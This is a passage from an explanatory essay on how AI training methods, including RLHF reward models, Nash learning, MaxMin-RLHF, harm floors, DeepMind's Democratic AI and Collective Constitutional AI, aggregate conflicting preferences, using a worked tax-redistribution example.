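All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. More data would not help, because no three scores can fit these preferences. Scores that matched the 55 per cent who prefer High to Middle and the 80 per cent who prefer Middle to Low would predict that 83 per cent prefer High to Low.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The predictions are right on average for High, Middle and Low. For example, High's predicted shares of 45 and 65 per cent average 55 per cent, as do its actual shares.

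Halpern and colleagues explain why this always happens in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. They define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those under comparison. The theorem is that one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof has three steps:

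1. Raising an answer's reward lowers the penalty for comparisons it won and increases the penalty for comparisons it lost.
2. At the best fit these effects cancel out. This happens when the answer's predicted average share equals its actual average share, which is its Borda score.
3. All the answers face the same set of rivals, so a higher reward always means a higher predicted average share. The answer with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher reward.

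The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the second step's equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training applies the Borda rule even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

In the example society, Middle has a Borda score of 0.625, High 0.55 and Low 0.325, so Middle gets the highest reward even though 55 of the 100 people prefer High. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. The libertarians do better under the Borda rule than under majority rule, because they score Middle at 2 and High at 0. Without their ratings, High would win by 0.69 to 0.66.

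A minority cannot rely on this. In the society with 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, Low beats Middle by 0.675 to 0.625, and the egalitarians get their worst outcome. The two minorities fare differently because the meritocrats in the middle rank High last.

### Near-copies of an answer

An answer's Borda score also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the model produces a second, slightly clumsier answer in favour of High, and everyone ranks it just below the original.

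| Answer | Borda score with three answers | With the near-copy added |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Near-copy of High | – | 0.367 |
| Middle | 0.625 | 0.567 |
| Low | 0.325 | 0.367 |

High now beats Middle, though nobody has changed their mind about tax. The near-copy gives High an easy win and Middle another narrow defeat.

The effect is unusually large here because everyone notices the difference between the two versions. If people could not tell them apart and split evenly, it would take five versions of High to overtake Middle. In general, when people like the versions equally, Middle beats High only if more than a sixth of the answers compared argue for Low. Libertarian answers help Middle because it beats Low by 80 to 20, while High beats Low by only 55 to 45. A model that rarely writes such answers will tend to end up with High, the result libertarians like least.

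This matters for language models because the model itself usually generates the answers that people compare. Halpern and colleagues note that its output tends to cluster around a few positions, each of which it can phrase in many ways. The number of versions of each position then reflects the model's tendencies as well as people's preferences.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving an answer less weight when other answers closely resemble it. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards, provided people's preferences barely change between near-identical answers. The example doesn't meet this condition, because everyone prefers the original to the clumsier version. Even if the two versions of High shared the weight of one answer, High would still beat Middle, by 0.617 to 0.583. The method would restore Middle's win if people split evenly between the versions.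 It also needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and somebody has to decide whether an economic argument for low taxes is close to an argument that taxation is theft.

### When developers keep only the majority's choice

Many prominent systems instead use data in which several raters judge each pair of answers and developers record only the answer that most of them preferred. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many two-way majority votes they win.

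In the example society, High wins two such votes, Middle wins one and Low wins none, so High gets the highest reward. The near-copy does not change the winner. But the recorded labels would be the same if only the 55 egalitarians had taken part. Developers who treat the other 45 people's answers as errors and remove them by majority vote lose the information that would have favoured a compromise.

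These labels also don't record how close the vote was, so a 55 to 45 split looks the same as a unanimous judgement. The Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops, or on other limits that developers set, not on how many people agreed.

### Small gaps and strong optimisation

When developers train the language model to earn higher scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

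Suppose the original model argues for each tax policy a third of the time. With the scores fitted above, training has the following effect:

| Strength of training (β) | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 0.02% |

At the highest strength, about one in 5,000 of the model's answers supports Low, although a fifth of the population ranks it first. Answers supporting High also become rare, even though more than half the population ranks it first, because Middle leads High by 0.21 points.

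The ministry needs a single draft, so it has to drop two of the three policies. Dropping them is harder to defend in a chatbot that talks to the whole population, since one person can read an argument for Low while another reads one for High. Compromise in the chatbot can therefore serve the libertarians badly. The model recommends a tax they dislike a little less than High, but almost nobody sees their arguments.

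### Who rates, and what the reward model can tell apart

So far the raters have matched the population. If egalitarians replaced 10 of the 20 libertarians in the rating pool, High's Borda score would rise to 0.65, Middle's would stay at 0.625, and High would win. A developer who recruits raters from one profession or country could easily skew the pool more than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that RLHF already gives people different weights depending on who joins the pool, and no one has to choose those weights openly.

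Raters can also gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who leans towards low taxes but sometimes wavers might pick the low-tax answer 73 per cent of the time. If she picked it every time, she would pull the model further towards her view. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of RLHF with raters who are not fully consistent, this kind of exaggeration always benefits the rater. A minority whose members always pick their side's answer could therefore gain more influence than its size would give it, but so could a majority.

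Real reward models cannot score every answer independently. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and apply the same formula to all of them, which in a simple version is a weighted sum. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall can get the unanimous one wrong. Training on pooled ratings can therefore override a view that egalitarians and libertarians share.

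More detailed features do not fully solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to separate answers that people judge differently. A coarse model might give the same score to "low taxes help growth" and "taxation wrongs people", even if libertarians care only about the second. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can fit, like those in the example society. Better features reduce the first kind of error but can increase the second, because they reveal more of the disagreement. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

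### How much welfare pooled ratings can lose

Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but little about how much they care. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. Eighty people prefer answer A by 0.05, and pick it only 73 per cent of the time because they barely mind which answer they get. Twenty people prefer B by a full point and pick it almost every time. A wins about 58 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, although B is better by a total of 20 points for its supporters and worse by a total of only 4 for everyone else.

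The same 58 per cent could also have come from 58 people who strongly prefer A and 42 who strongly prefer B, and then A would give the higher total. Training on pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculated in 2025 how bad this can get, and Halpern and colleagues summarise their results. They measure a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any method could achieve divided by the average utility the method in question achieves, in the worst case consistent with the data. A distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible. The result depends on how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility, which the researchers call η (eta). In the example above, η is 20.

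For large η, RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the original model has a distortion of at least about η and at most proportional to η². No method that asks each rater for a single comparison can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. As a rough guide, when η is 20, RLHF might achieve a twentieth of the possible utility or less, while the best available method could guarantee about a tenth.

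These are worst cases, and Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary ones. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. This is compatible with the Borda result because it describes a model that still chooses between two answers with the probabilities its training data imply. Stronger optimisation would make the model choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

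If raters are consistent and the same mix of people rates every question, this becomes the random decider from the example society. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied four sets of real choices. For each set, the table shows how much welfare such a lottery lost compared with maximising the utilitarian sum, and how evenly people divided on an average question.

| Choices about | Average split | Welfare lost |
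|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

The lottery lost more welfare when people were more evenly divided. A tax question that splits the population 55 to 45 divides people more evenly than the average question in any of the four sets. This suggests a larger loss, but four data points are too few to predict its size.

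The food data are the closest of the four to redistribution. They come from 412 Food Rescue, a programme that passes on donated food. Nineteen people involved in the programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients, who differed in seven respects, including poverty, income, distance and how much food they had already received. Each participant makes up about 5 per cent of the sample, so the 31 per cent figure might be quite different with another 19 people. The participants were also distributing donations, so the data don't measure how people would react to paying for the food through a compulsory tax.

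Collecting more information from each rater could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how many people hold each pattern of preferences. With only one comparison from each, developers cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one divided between strong opposing views. The time a rater takes to answer may also give some indication of how strongly they feel. Developers would need to record which ratings came from the same person, and would still have to decide how to combine the preferences they found.

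### Training on the comparisons directly

One alternative to the single score is Nash learning from human feedback. Developers train a model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of a rival model, which also improves. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time.

If majority preferences form a cycle, the model has to vary its answers. In the earlier example of three people dividing 90 dollars, each division loses to one of the others, and the method selects each a third of the time. A reward model would have to represent this cycle as a ranking or a tie.

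According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion of about η/2, the limit that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved. But if one answer beats every other in a two-way vote, the method follows majority rule and always chooses that answer, unless developers hold the model close to its original behaviour. In the example society it chooses High, although Middle has the higher total utility. If the egalitarians and libertarians swapped places, it would choose Low. Nash learning's guarantee applies to total utility in the worst case and does not protect any particular minority.

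### Training for the worst-off group

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, an early attempt to protect minorities directly. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each group. It then applies the worst-off rule by training one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst.

If the model had to give the same answer every time, the best choice by this standard would be Middle, where the lowest score is the libertarians' 2. A language model can raise that minimum by varying its answers. If it argues for High 44 per cent of the time, Middle 8 per cent and Low 48 per cent, every group's average score is exactly 4.96, and no other mix has a higher minimum. Protecting the worst-off group this way lowers the average across the whole society from 6.75 under Middle to 4.96, a drop of about a quarter.

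Drawing each answer from this mix might be a reasonable way for a chatbot to treat a divided public, since libertarians and egalitarians would both see their case made often. But it would be a strange way to set a tax, because the ministry needs one draft, and choosing it this way would be close to tossing a coin between the two extremes.

The method also requires comparing scores across groups, which ratings alone do not allow. A Bradley-Terry model fixes the gaps between a group's scores but not their zero point, so the data do not show whether a libertarian under Middle is worse off than an egalitarian under Low. Developers have to align the groups' scores by some convention, and their choice can change which group the method protects. They also choose how many groups to look for, and if they choose only two, the libertarians may be grouped with the meritocrats, who outnumber them.

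### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a less drastic approach, harm floors, which maximise total welfare above a guaranteed minimum. Harm floors rely on what the researchers call impact space, which summarises all of a model's effects on people's welfare in a short list of numbers.

Suppose the answers to tax questions differ in two features, how much they reduce inequality and how far they avoid compulsion. On one question, the first answer scores 2 higher than the second on reducing inequality and 1 lower on avoiding compulsion. A model that always picks the first answer has an impact of half that difference, or (1, −0.5), compared with a model that chooses at random. A person's welfare is the sum of each impact multiplied by the weight they give that feature. An egalitarian who gives inequality a weight of 3 and compulsion a weight of 1 gains 2.5, while a libertarian with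 weights of 1 and 4 loses 1.

A floor of zero means that nobody may do worse than under a model that chooses at random. If this were the only question, the model would have to choose at random, because favouring either answer would harm somebody. Suppose there is also an equally common question about simplifying tax forms, where one answer is better by 1 on compulsion and no different on inequality. Both people prefer that answer, which gives the libertarian 2 and the egalitarian 0.5. If the model gives that answer and always gives the egalitarian answer about redistribution, the averages over the two questions are 0.5 for the libertarian and 1.5 for the egalitarian, so neither falls below the floor.

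This is why harm floors require little sacrifice, but they protect the libertarian's overall welfare, not her view on any particular subject. She may think simpler forms do not compensate for being taxed against her will. The method cannot represent that objection because it assumes that gains on one feature can always make up for losses on another.

Welfare is a linear function of impact, so a computer can use standard methods to find the best model under any set of floors. Designers can also choose other limits, such as letting nobody lose more than 5 per cent of the most they could gain from any model. Another limit, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, allows a person to lose more when the gain to society is larger. Under that rule, the libertarians' protection would shrink as the egalitarians' gain from High tax grew.

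In the language model data, a few people with unusual preferences were the reason the floors left everyone else worse off. They are also the minority the floors exist to protect, so the finding can support opposite conclusions. A utilitarian may object that protecting a handful of people harms everyone else too much, and one of them may reply that without the floor, the model's choices would match her preferences less well than a coin toss.

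The floors also protect people only as well as the model estimates their preferences. With about 57 comparisons per person, the fitted preferences predicted 74.5 per cent of the choices held back for testing. An outlier might fall below her real floor while the calculation places her above it. Developers can reduce that risk by asking more questions, but they must keep each person's ratings separate to apply the floors at all, because pooled, anonymous data doesn't show whether 20 ratings for Low came from 20 libertarians or from one person.

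## An AI system trained to win votes on redistribution

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to design a sharing rule that people would vote for. They did not give it a principle of justice. It learned from the votes of people who had just earned money under the rules they were voting on, whereas people who rate a language model's answers about tax do not have to live under the tax they prefer.

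### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds together. In every round, one randomly chosen player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount: 2, 4, 6 or 8 coins, depending on the group. In some groups, everyone receives 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and puts the rest into a common fund, which the researchers multiply by 1.6. A rule then divides the fund among the players. Coins that players keep are not multiplied or redistributed. The coins convert into real money, up to about 8 pounds per person including a base payment.

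The researchers wrote three rules as rivals for the system:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players put in, so giving 4 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and put in 2, 4, 4 and 4. The fund holds 14 coins, which grow to 22.4.

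| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poorer player | Rich player's total, with the 8 coins she kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Libertarian | 3.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the rich player gave a fifth of her coins and the others gave all of theirs. The fractions add up to 3.2, so she gets 0.2/3.2, or a sixteenth of the fund.

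She receives the most under the strict egalitarian rule here because she gave so little. If she had put in all 10 coins, she would have received 8.8 under either egalitarian rule and 16 under the libertarian one.

The rules also change how giving affects a player's earnings. Under strict egalitarian sharing, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she gives, so each player earns more by keeping her coins and letting others give. Under the libertarian rule, she gets back 1.6 coins for each one she gives, so she earns the most by giving everything. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, when the poorer players give everything, the rich player ends the round with 10 coins if she gives nothing and 8.8 if she gives everything.

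In a first experiment with 756 people, behaviour largely followed these incentives. Contributions fell over time under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to give more, but the rich player in each group did not, and gave less when the others were poorer.

The names of the rules match the three fairness views only roughly. Starting coins are pure luck, so a meritocrat's view is probably closest to the liberal egalitarian rule, which rewards people for what they do with their coins regardless of how many they started with. None of the rules makes final incomes equal, because none redistributes the coins people keep.

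### Training on imitated players

Letting the system practise on real people would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built imitations:

1. They recorded about 4,000 people playing pilot games and trained neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next.
2. They gave these simulated players votes, using a formula based on how people had voted in the pilots.
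3. They trained another network to divide the fund. It saw each player's coins and contributions in the current round and set everyone's share. Over 10,000 steps of simulated games, training adjusted it to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of hand-written rules.
4. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

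The voting formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model used for reward models. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was the amount the fund paid them divided by their starting coins. Let x be the difference in this ratio between two rules, summed over the game. The simulated player votes for the rule with the higher total with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.4x). If one rule pays four more coins over the whole game, x is 1 for a player who starts each round with 4 coins and 0.4 for one who starts with 10. The poorer player then votes for the more generous rule 80 per cent of the time and the richer player 64 per cent.

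A system trained to win votes therefore has two reasons to favour the poorer players. They cast three of the four votes, and each of their votes costs fewer coins to win.

Training produced a rule, called the AI rule below, that pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. But it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half. In the worked round, the rich player's 2 coins would have earned her almost nothing, and the poorer players would have shared nearly all of the 22.4. Koster and colleagues call the rule a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, since it compensates people for a poor start and penalises those who live off others' contributions.

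### How people voted

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Nobody explained either rule to them, so they had to judge from experience.

The AI rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against strict egalitarian sharing, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. Its share in the last contest depended on how unequal the group was. It won 64.5 per cent when everyone started with 10 coins, but 47.4 per cent across the two most unequal settings, where the poorer players started with 2 or 4, which is too close to half to show a preference either way.

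The AI rule also beat human designers. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them 2 pounds for every vote they won. In groups whose players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4 per cent of players preferred the AI rule to the human designers' choices. The human designers were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a small payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously.

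Each rule's chance of governing the final rounds equaled its share of the group's four votes, so the majority's choice could lose, although Koster and colleagues call these votes majoritarian elections. This is the random decider from the example society. A rich player who cast the only vote for the libertarian rule still had a one in four chance of playing under it.

### How the richer players voted

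Each unequal group has only one rich player, so the overall percentages don't show her view. Koster and colleagues also published the votes separately for richer and poorer players. The table adds up these votes across the four unequal settings. The column for all votes also includes groups where everyone started with 10 coins.

| Rival to the AI rule | All votes for the AI rule | Richer players, unequal groups | Poorer players, unequal groups |
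|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 44% (68 of 153) | 72% (329 of 459) |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 22% (32 of 147) | 77% (339 of 441) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 56% (192 of 343) | 50% (519 of 1,029) |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 57.2% | 71% (104 of 147) | 56% (246 of 441) |

Nearly four in five rich players preferred the libertarian rule, but the poorer players outvoted them. More than half of the rich players also preferred strict egalitarian sharing, probably because they could keep their coins and still collect a quarter of what the others put in.

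Poorer players did not always favour the AI rule, however. When it was put against the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal setting, 61 per cent of rich players voted for the AI rule, but only 41 per cent of poorer players did. The exact gap is uncertain because the comparison included only 88 rich players and votes within a group are not independent.

These votes are weaker evidence of people's principles than the spectator experiments are, because the players had money at stake. After voting, they answered seven questions about the two rules. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the best predictor of a vote by far was which rule a player expected to leave them personally better off. Answers about which rule was fairer also predicted votes, but less well. Dworkin might regard this as an advantage, because he wanted to count only preferences about one's own life. It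 is a drawback for a finance ministry that wants to know what its citizens think is just, since a rich egalitarian and a rich libertarian may well have voted the same way.

### Why ignoring the rich player lost votes

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule with simulated players that adjusted their contributions from round to round to raise their own income, instead of imitating people's contributions. These players voted by the same formula as before.

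In unequal groups, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. This failed with real people, even though the poorer players held three of the four votes, because the rich player soon stopped contributing.

In the worked example, if all four players put in everything they have, the fund grows to 35.2 coins, and a rule that gives the rich player nothing can pay the others 11.7 each. Once she stops contributing, the fund is only 19.2 coins, which leaves them 6.4 each. They could have had that much under the libertarian rule. In the experiment, groups earned less overall under the rule that gives the rich player nothing than under the AI rule, and even the poorer players gave the former only 44 per cent of their votes.

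When everyone started with 10 coins, the two trained rules were about equally popular. Koster and colleagues conclude that data from real people may be crucial for designing such rules, at least when people start out unequal.

This result is somewhat reassuring for minorities, but only for those with a large contribution to withhold. When the rich player stops contributing, the fund shrinks by 45 per cent. In a group with three rich players on 10 coins and one poor player on 2, the poor player's withdrawal would shrink it by about 6 per cent, from 51.2 to 48. A system trained to win votes in that group would gain little from keeping her contributing. Koster and colleagues did not test groups with a rich majority.

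Taxes are also compulsory, unlike contributions in the game, although people can reduce what they pay by working less, moving abroad or hiding income. The AI rule never forces anyone to contribute, so it could win votes from people who object to compulsory redistribution but do not mind a fund they can stay out of.

The experiment also doesn't solve the example society's problem. The three tax policies there are fixed, so a system trained on votes would choose High tax, the majority's favourite. In the game, the need to keep the rich player contributing pushed the system towards compromise. That need doesn't arise in the example society, because the utilities in its table already include each policy's effect on the economy.

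### The tyranny of the majority

Koster and colleagues warn that their method may favour the many at the expense of the few, a problem known as the tyranny of the majority. They consider this less serious in their own experiment because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions.

That reassurance will persuade an egalitarian more than a libertarian. Libertarians object to redistribution because a poorer majority can vote itself a richer minority's money, and the experiment was set up to have such a majority. The argument also doesn't apply to a minority that is poor, or one defined by its convictions instead of its income.

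As a possible remedy, the preprint suggests changing the system's training goal to combine votes with strict or flexible constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, much as laws often protect minorities from elected governments. It neither recommends nor rejects this change, and says there are no straightforward solutions.

Suppose each rich player's vote in the unequal groups counted three times, so that rich and poor had equal weight. Based on the published votes, the AI rule would still beat both egalitarian rules, but its share against the libertarian rule would fall from 63 per cent to 49. A system trained with those weights would presumably have learned a different rule, more favourable to the rich. Someone would have to choose the weights before training.

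### The AI Economist

An earlier project did not involve voters. *The AI Economist* (2020) trained a system to set income taxes in a simulated economy, where artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. More skilled builders earn more. The tax revenue goes back to everyone in equal payments. The workers learn to maximise their after-tax income, allowing for the effort of working. The system learns to maximise a goal that its designers chose.

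The goal was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, where equality is based on the Gini coefficient and productivity is total income. The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the next best system, which followed a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

Whether the learned taxes beat the untaxed market depends on the goal. The designers' measure multiplies equality by productivity, and on it the taxes score about 31 per cent higher, since 1.47 × 0.89 is 1.31. Someone who cared only about productivity would prefer the untaxed market. Someone in between could give equality less weight by raising it to a power below 1 before multiplying, and on these figures the untaxed market would score higher if the power were below about 0.3. No version of the formula accounts for the objection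 that taxing people is wrong whatever it achieves.

A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), presents this flexibility as an advantage, because the same method can find good taxes for whichever goal a designer picks. It tested two goals, the product of equality and productivity and a sum of utilities that gives more weight to people with low incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews this work and cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the goal chosen. The ranking also may not hold if people respond to taxes in ways the simulation leaves out.

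In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the researchers behind Democratic AI, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the original study produced marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes. They call this regressive and politically unpalatable. A government would struggle to defend taking up to 80 cents of a poor worker's next dollar, even though the equal payments could still leave low earners better off overall.

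Training on votes means the designer doesn't have to decide how much output to trade for equality, but the designer still makes other choices. Koster and colleagues chose how unequal the groups would be, which rules the system had to beat and that every vote would count equally. They recruited players from Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing websites, so the rule reflects those people's preferences. They also showed players an equal split as the "original" earnings before each referee's adjustment, which might have made equality look like the default. When they checked some settings by first adding a round of games under the libertarian rule, players still preferred the AI rule.

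### Later experiments

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to choose a rival rule by having two copies of the same rule compete for the votes of real groups. Because the copies were identical, the two games differed only in how people happened to play, and the votes showed which kind of game people preferred. The researchers trained the next version on simulated players who had learned from those votes, and repeated the process for seven rounds of data collection with 1,656 people. The final rule was more popular than a strong hand-designed one. The method resembles Nash learning from human feedback, and also gives minorities no particular protection.

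More recent work has partly returned to goals chosen by the designer. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to allocate a shared resource to people who could either give some back or keep it all. The system was trained to maximise the players' total return, not their approval. A simulation without human players, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), found that equal sharing can weaken the incentive to contribute, while sharing in proportion to contributions can turn an early advantage into a lasting one. Its results favour some redistribution to protect people when resources are scarce.

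*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes another experiment, in which groups of five voted on how to divide a common fund over 25 rounds, without an AI designer. Each person received 10 units of money per round. Voting was free in some groups and cost 1 or 3 units in others. In Democratic AI, voting was free and part of the game, so this complication did not arise. If a ministry trained a system on voluntary votes, the system would learn mostly from people with the time and interest to vote.

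Tacchetti and colleagues accept that simple majority voting may disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. They also say that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or elected leaders. They describe such research as still mostly proof of concept. Koster and colleagues had said in 2022 that they were not proposing government by AI, and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt anything a system designs.

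The review also warns that people who know their behaviour will train a system may behave differently to influence the result. A player with a few pounds at stake has little reason to do this, but a taxpayer whose contributions and votes would help set next year's tax rates has much more. Organised groups on either side could also coordinate their members' behaviour.

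## Asking the public to write an AI system's principles

Votes and ratings show which options people prefer but not the principles behind their choices. Developers can instead write the principles down in plain language. Constitutional AI, a training method from the American AI company Anthropic, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

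Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution for Claude, the company's language model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public participation in technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to produce a different one.

### How the public constitution came about

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because many volunteers in an unscreened pilot had submitted irrelevant statements.

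Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

One of the statements the moderators removed before the final selection was that the AI should report illegal activity, on the technical grounds that a chatbot couldn't do so. But a system with access to email could report a suspected tax evader, and whether an AI system should help the state enforce its laws is a question about state coercion.

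Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this case there were two clusters, with about 65 and 35 per cent of the participants.

The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The size of the groups doesn't affect the score, so if everyone in the larger group but only 60 per cent of the smaller one agrees, the score is 0.6, even though 86 per cent of all participants agree.

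The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90 and 80 per cent support would narrowly have failed. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as 75 instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

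To train a model on these instructions, developers have it write two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle. They then use these picks the way RLHF uses human ratings. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including some human ratings of helpfulness.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow each of their principles.

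### The statements about liberty and collective welfare

Two of the rejected statements come close to the dispute between egalitarians and libertarians. One was that the AI should put "the interests of the collective or common good" ahead of people's individual preferences and rights. The other was that it should "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both failed for lack of agreement across the two groups. The researchers had written both as part of the original 21 and marked them as potentially controversial.

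They had marked six other starting statements the same way, including ones about free speech, historical injustices and marginalised communities. Of the eight, only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the public constitution.

One principle in the public constitution favours responses that respect people's rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection from discrimination. An egalitarian and a libertarian could both vote for this principle, since each thinks their own tax policy respects those rights. It therefore doesn't help the finance ministry choose between High tax and Low tax.

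Anthropic's own constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, mentions property rights in one principle and rights to health care and an adequate standard of living in another. The public version mentions none of these. Neither constitution ranks its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

A model trained without a disputed principle can still pick up political views from the text it was first trained on and from human ratings. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that both models' answers to opinion polls were slightly closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers matched those of every political group a little less closely than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined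 to answer more often.

The researchers also found little polarisation and suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. That seems too optimistic for redistribution, because participants agreed about how a chatbot should behave but weren't asked about taxes. Most of the statements were about honesty, politeness and avoiding harm, on which Americans of different parties have little reason to disagree.

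### What a consensus filter does to a minority

Suppose the members of the example society vote on three statements, each recommending one of the tax policies, and that a person's chance of agreeing is a tenth of the utility they get from the policy. An egalitarian, who gets a utility of 7 from Middle, has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the statement for it. The table shows the consensus scores for different ways of grouping the population.

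| Opinion groups | High tax | Middle | Low tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | 0 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Egalitarians; meritocrats with libertarians | 0.222 | 0.451 | 0 |
| Egalitarians with meritocrats; libertarians | 0 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

No policy scores near the 0.723 cut-off, so a constitution produced this way would not mention tax. If the ministry dropped the cut-off and took the highest score, Middle would always win, but only narrowly in the last row, where the 20 libertarians have as much influence as the other 80 people together. With three separate groups, the scores would stay the same even if there were 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians.

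A minority gets this protection only if the algorithm identifies it as a group. Suppose a tenth of the participants in the American exercise had rejected a statement that everyone else accepted. The statement would have narrowly failed if they all belonged to the smaller cluster, where agreement would have fallen to about 71 per cent, but passed if they all belonged to the larger one, where agreement would have been about 85 per cent. Americans who object to all state coercion may well be too few to form their own cluster.

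*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model. That is not quite fair, since a bare majority was far from enough. But the objection holds for people who disagree with their own cluster, because the cluster can outvote them.

### Using AI to write statements people can agree on

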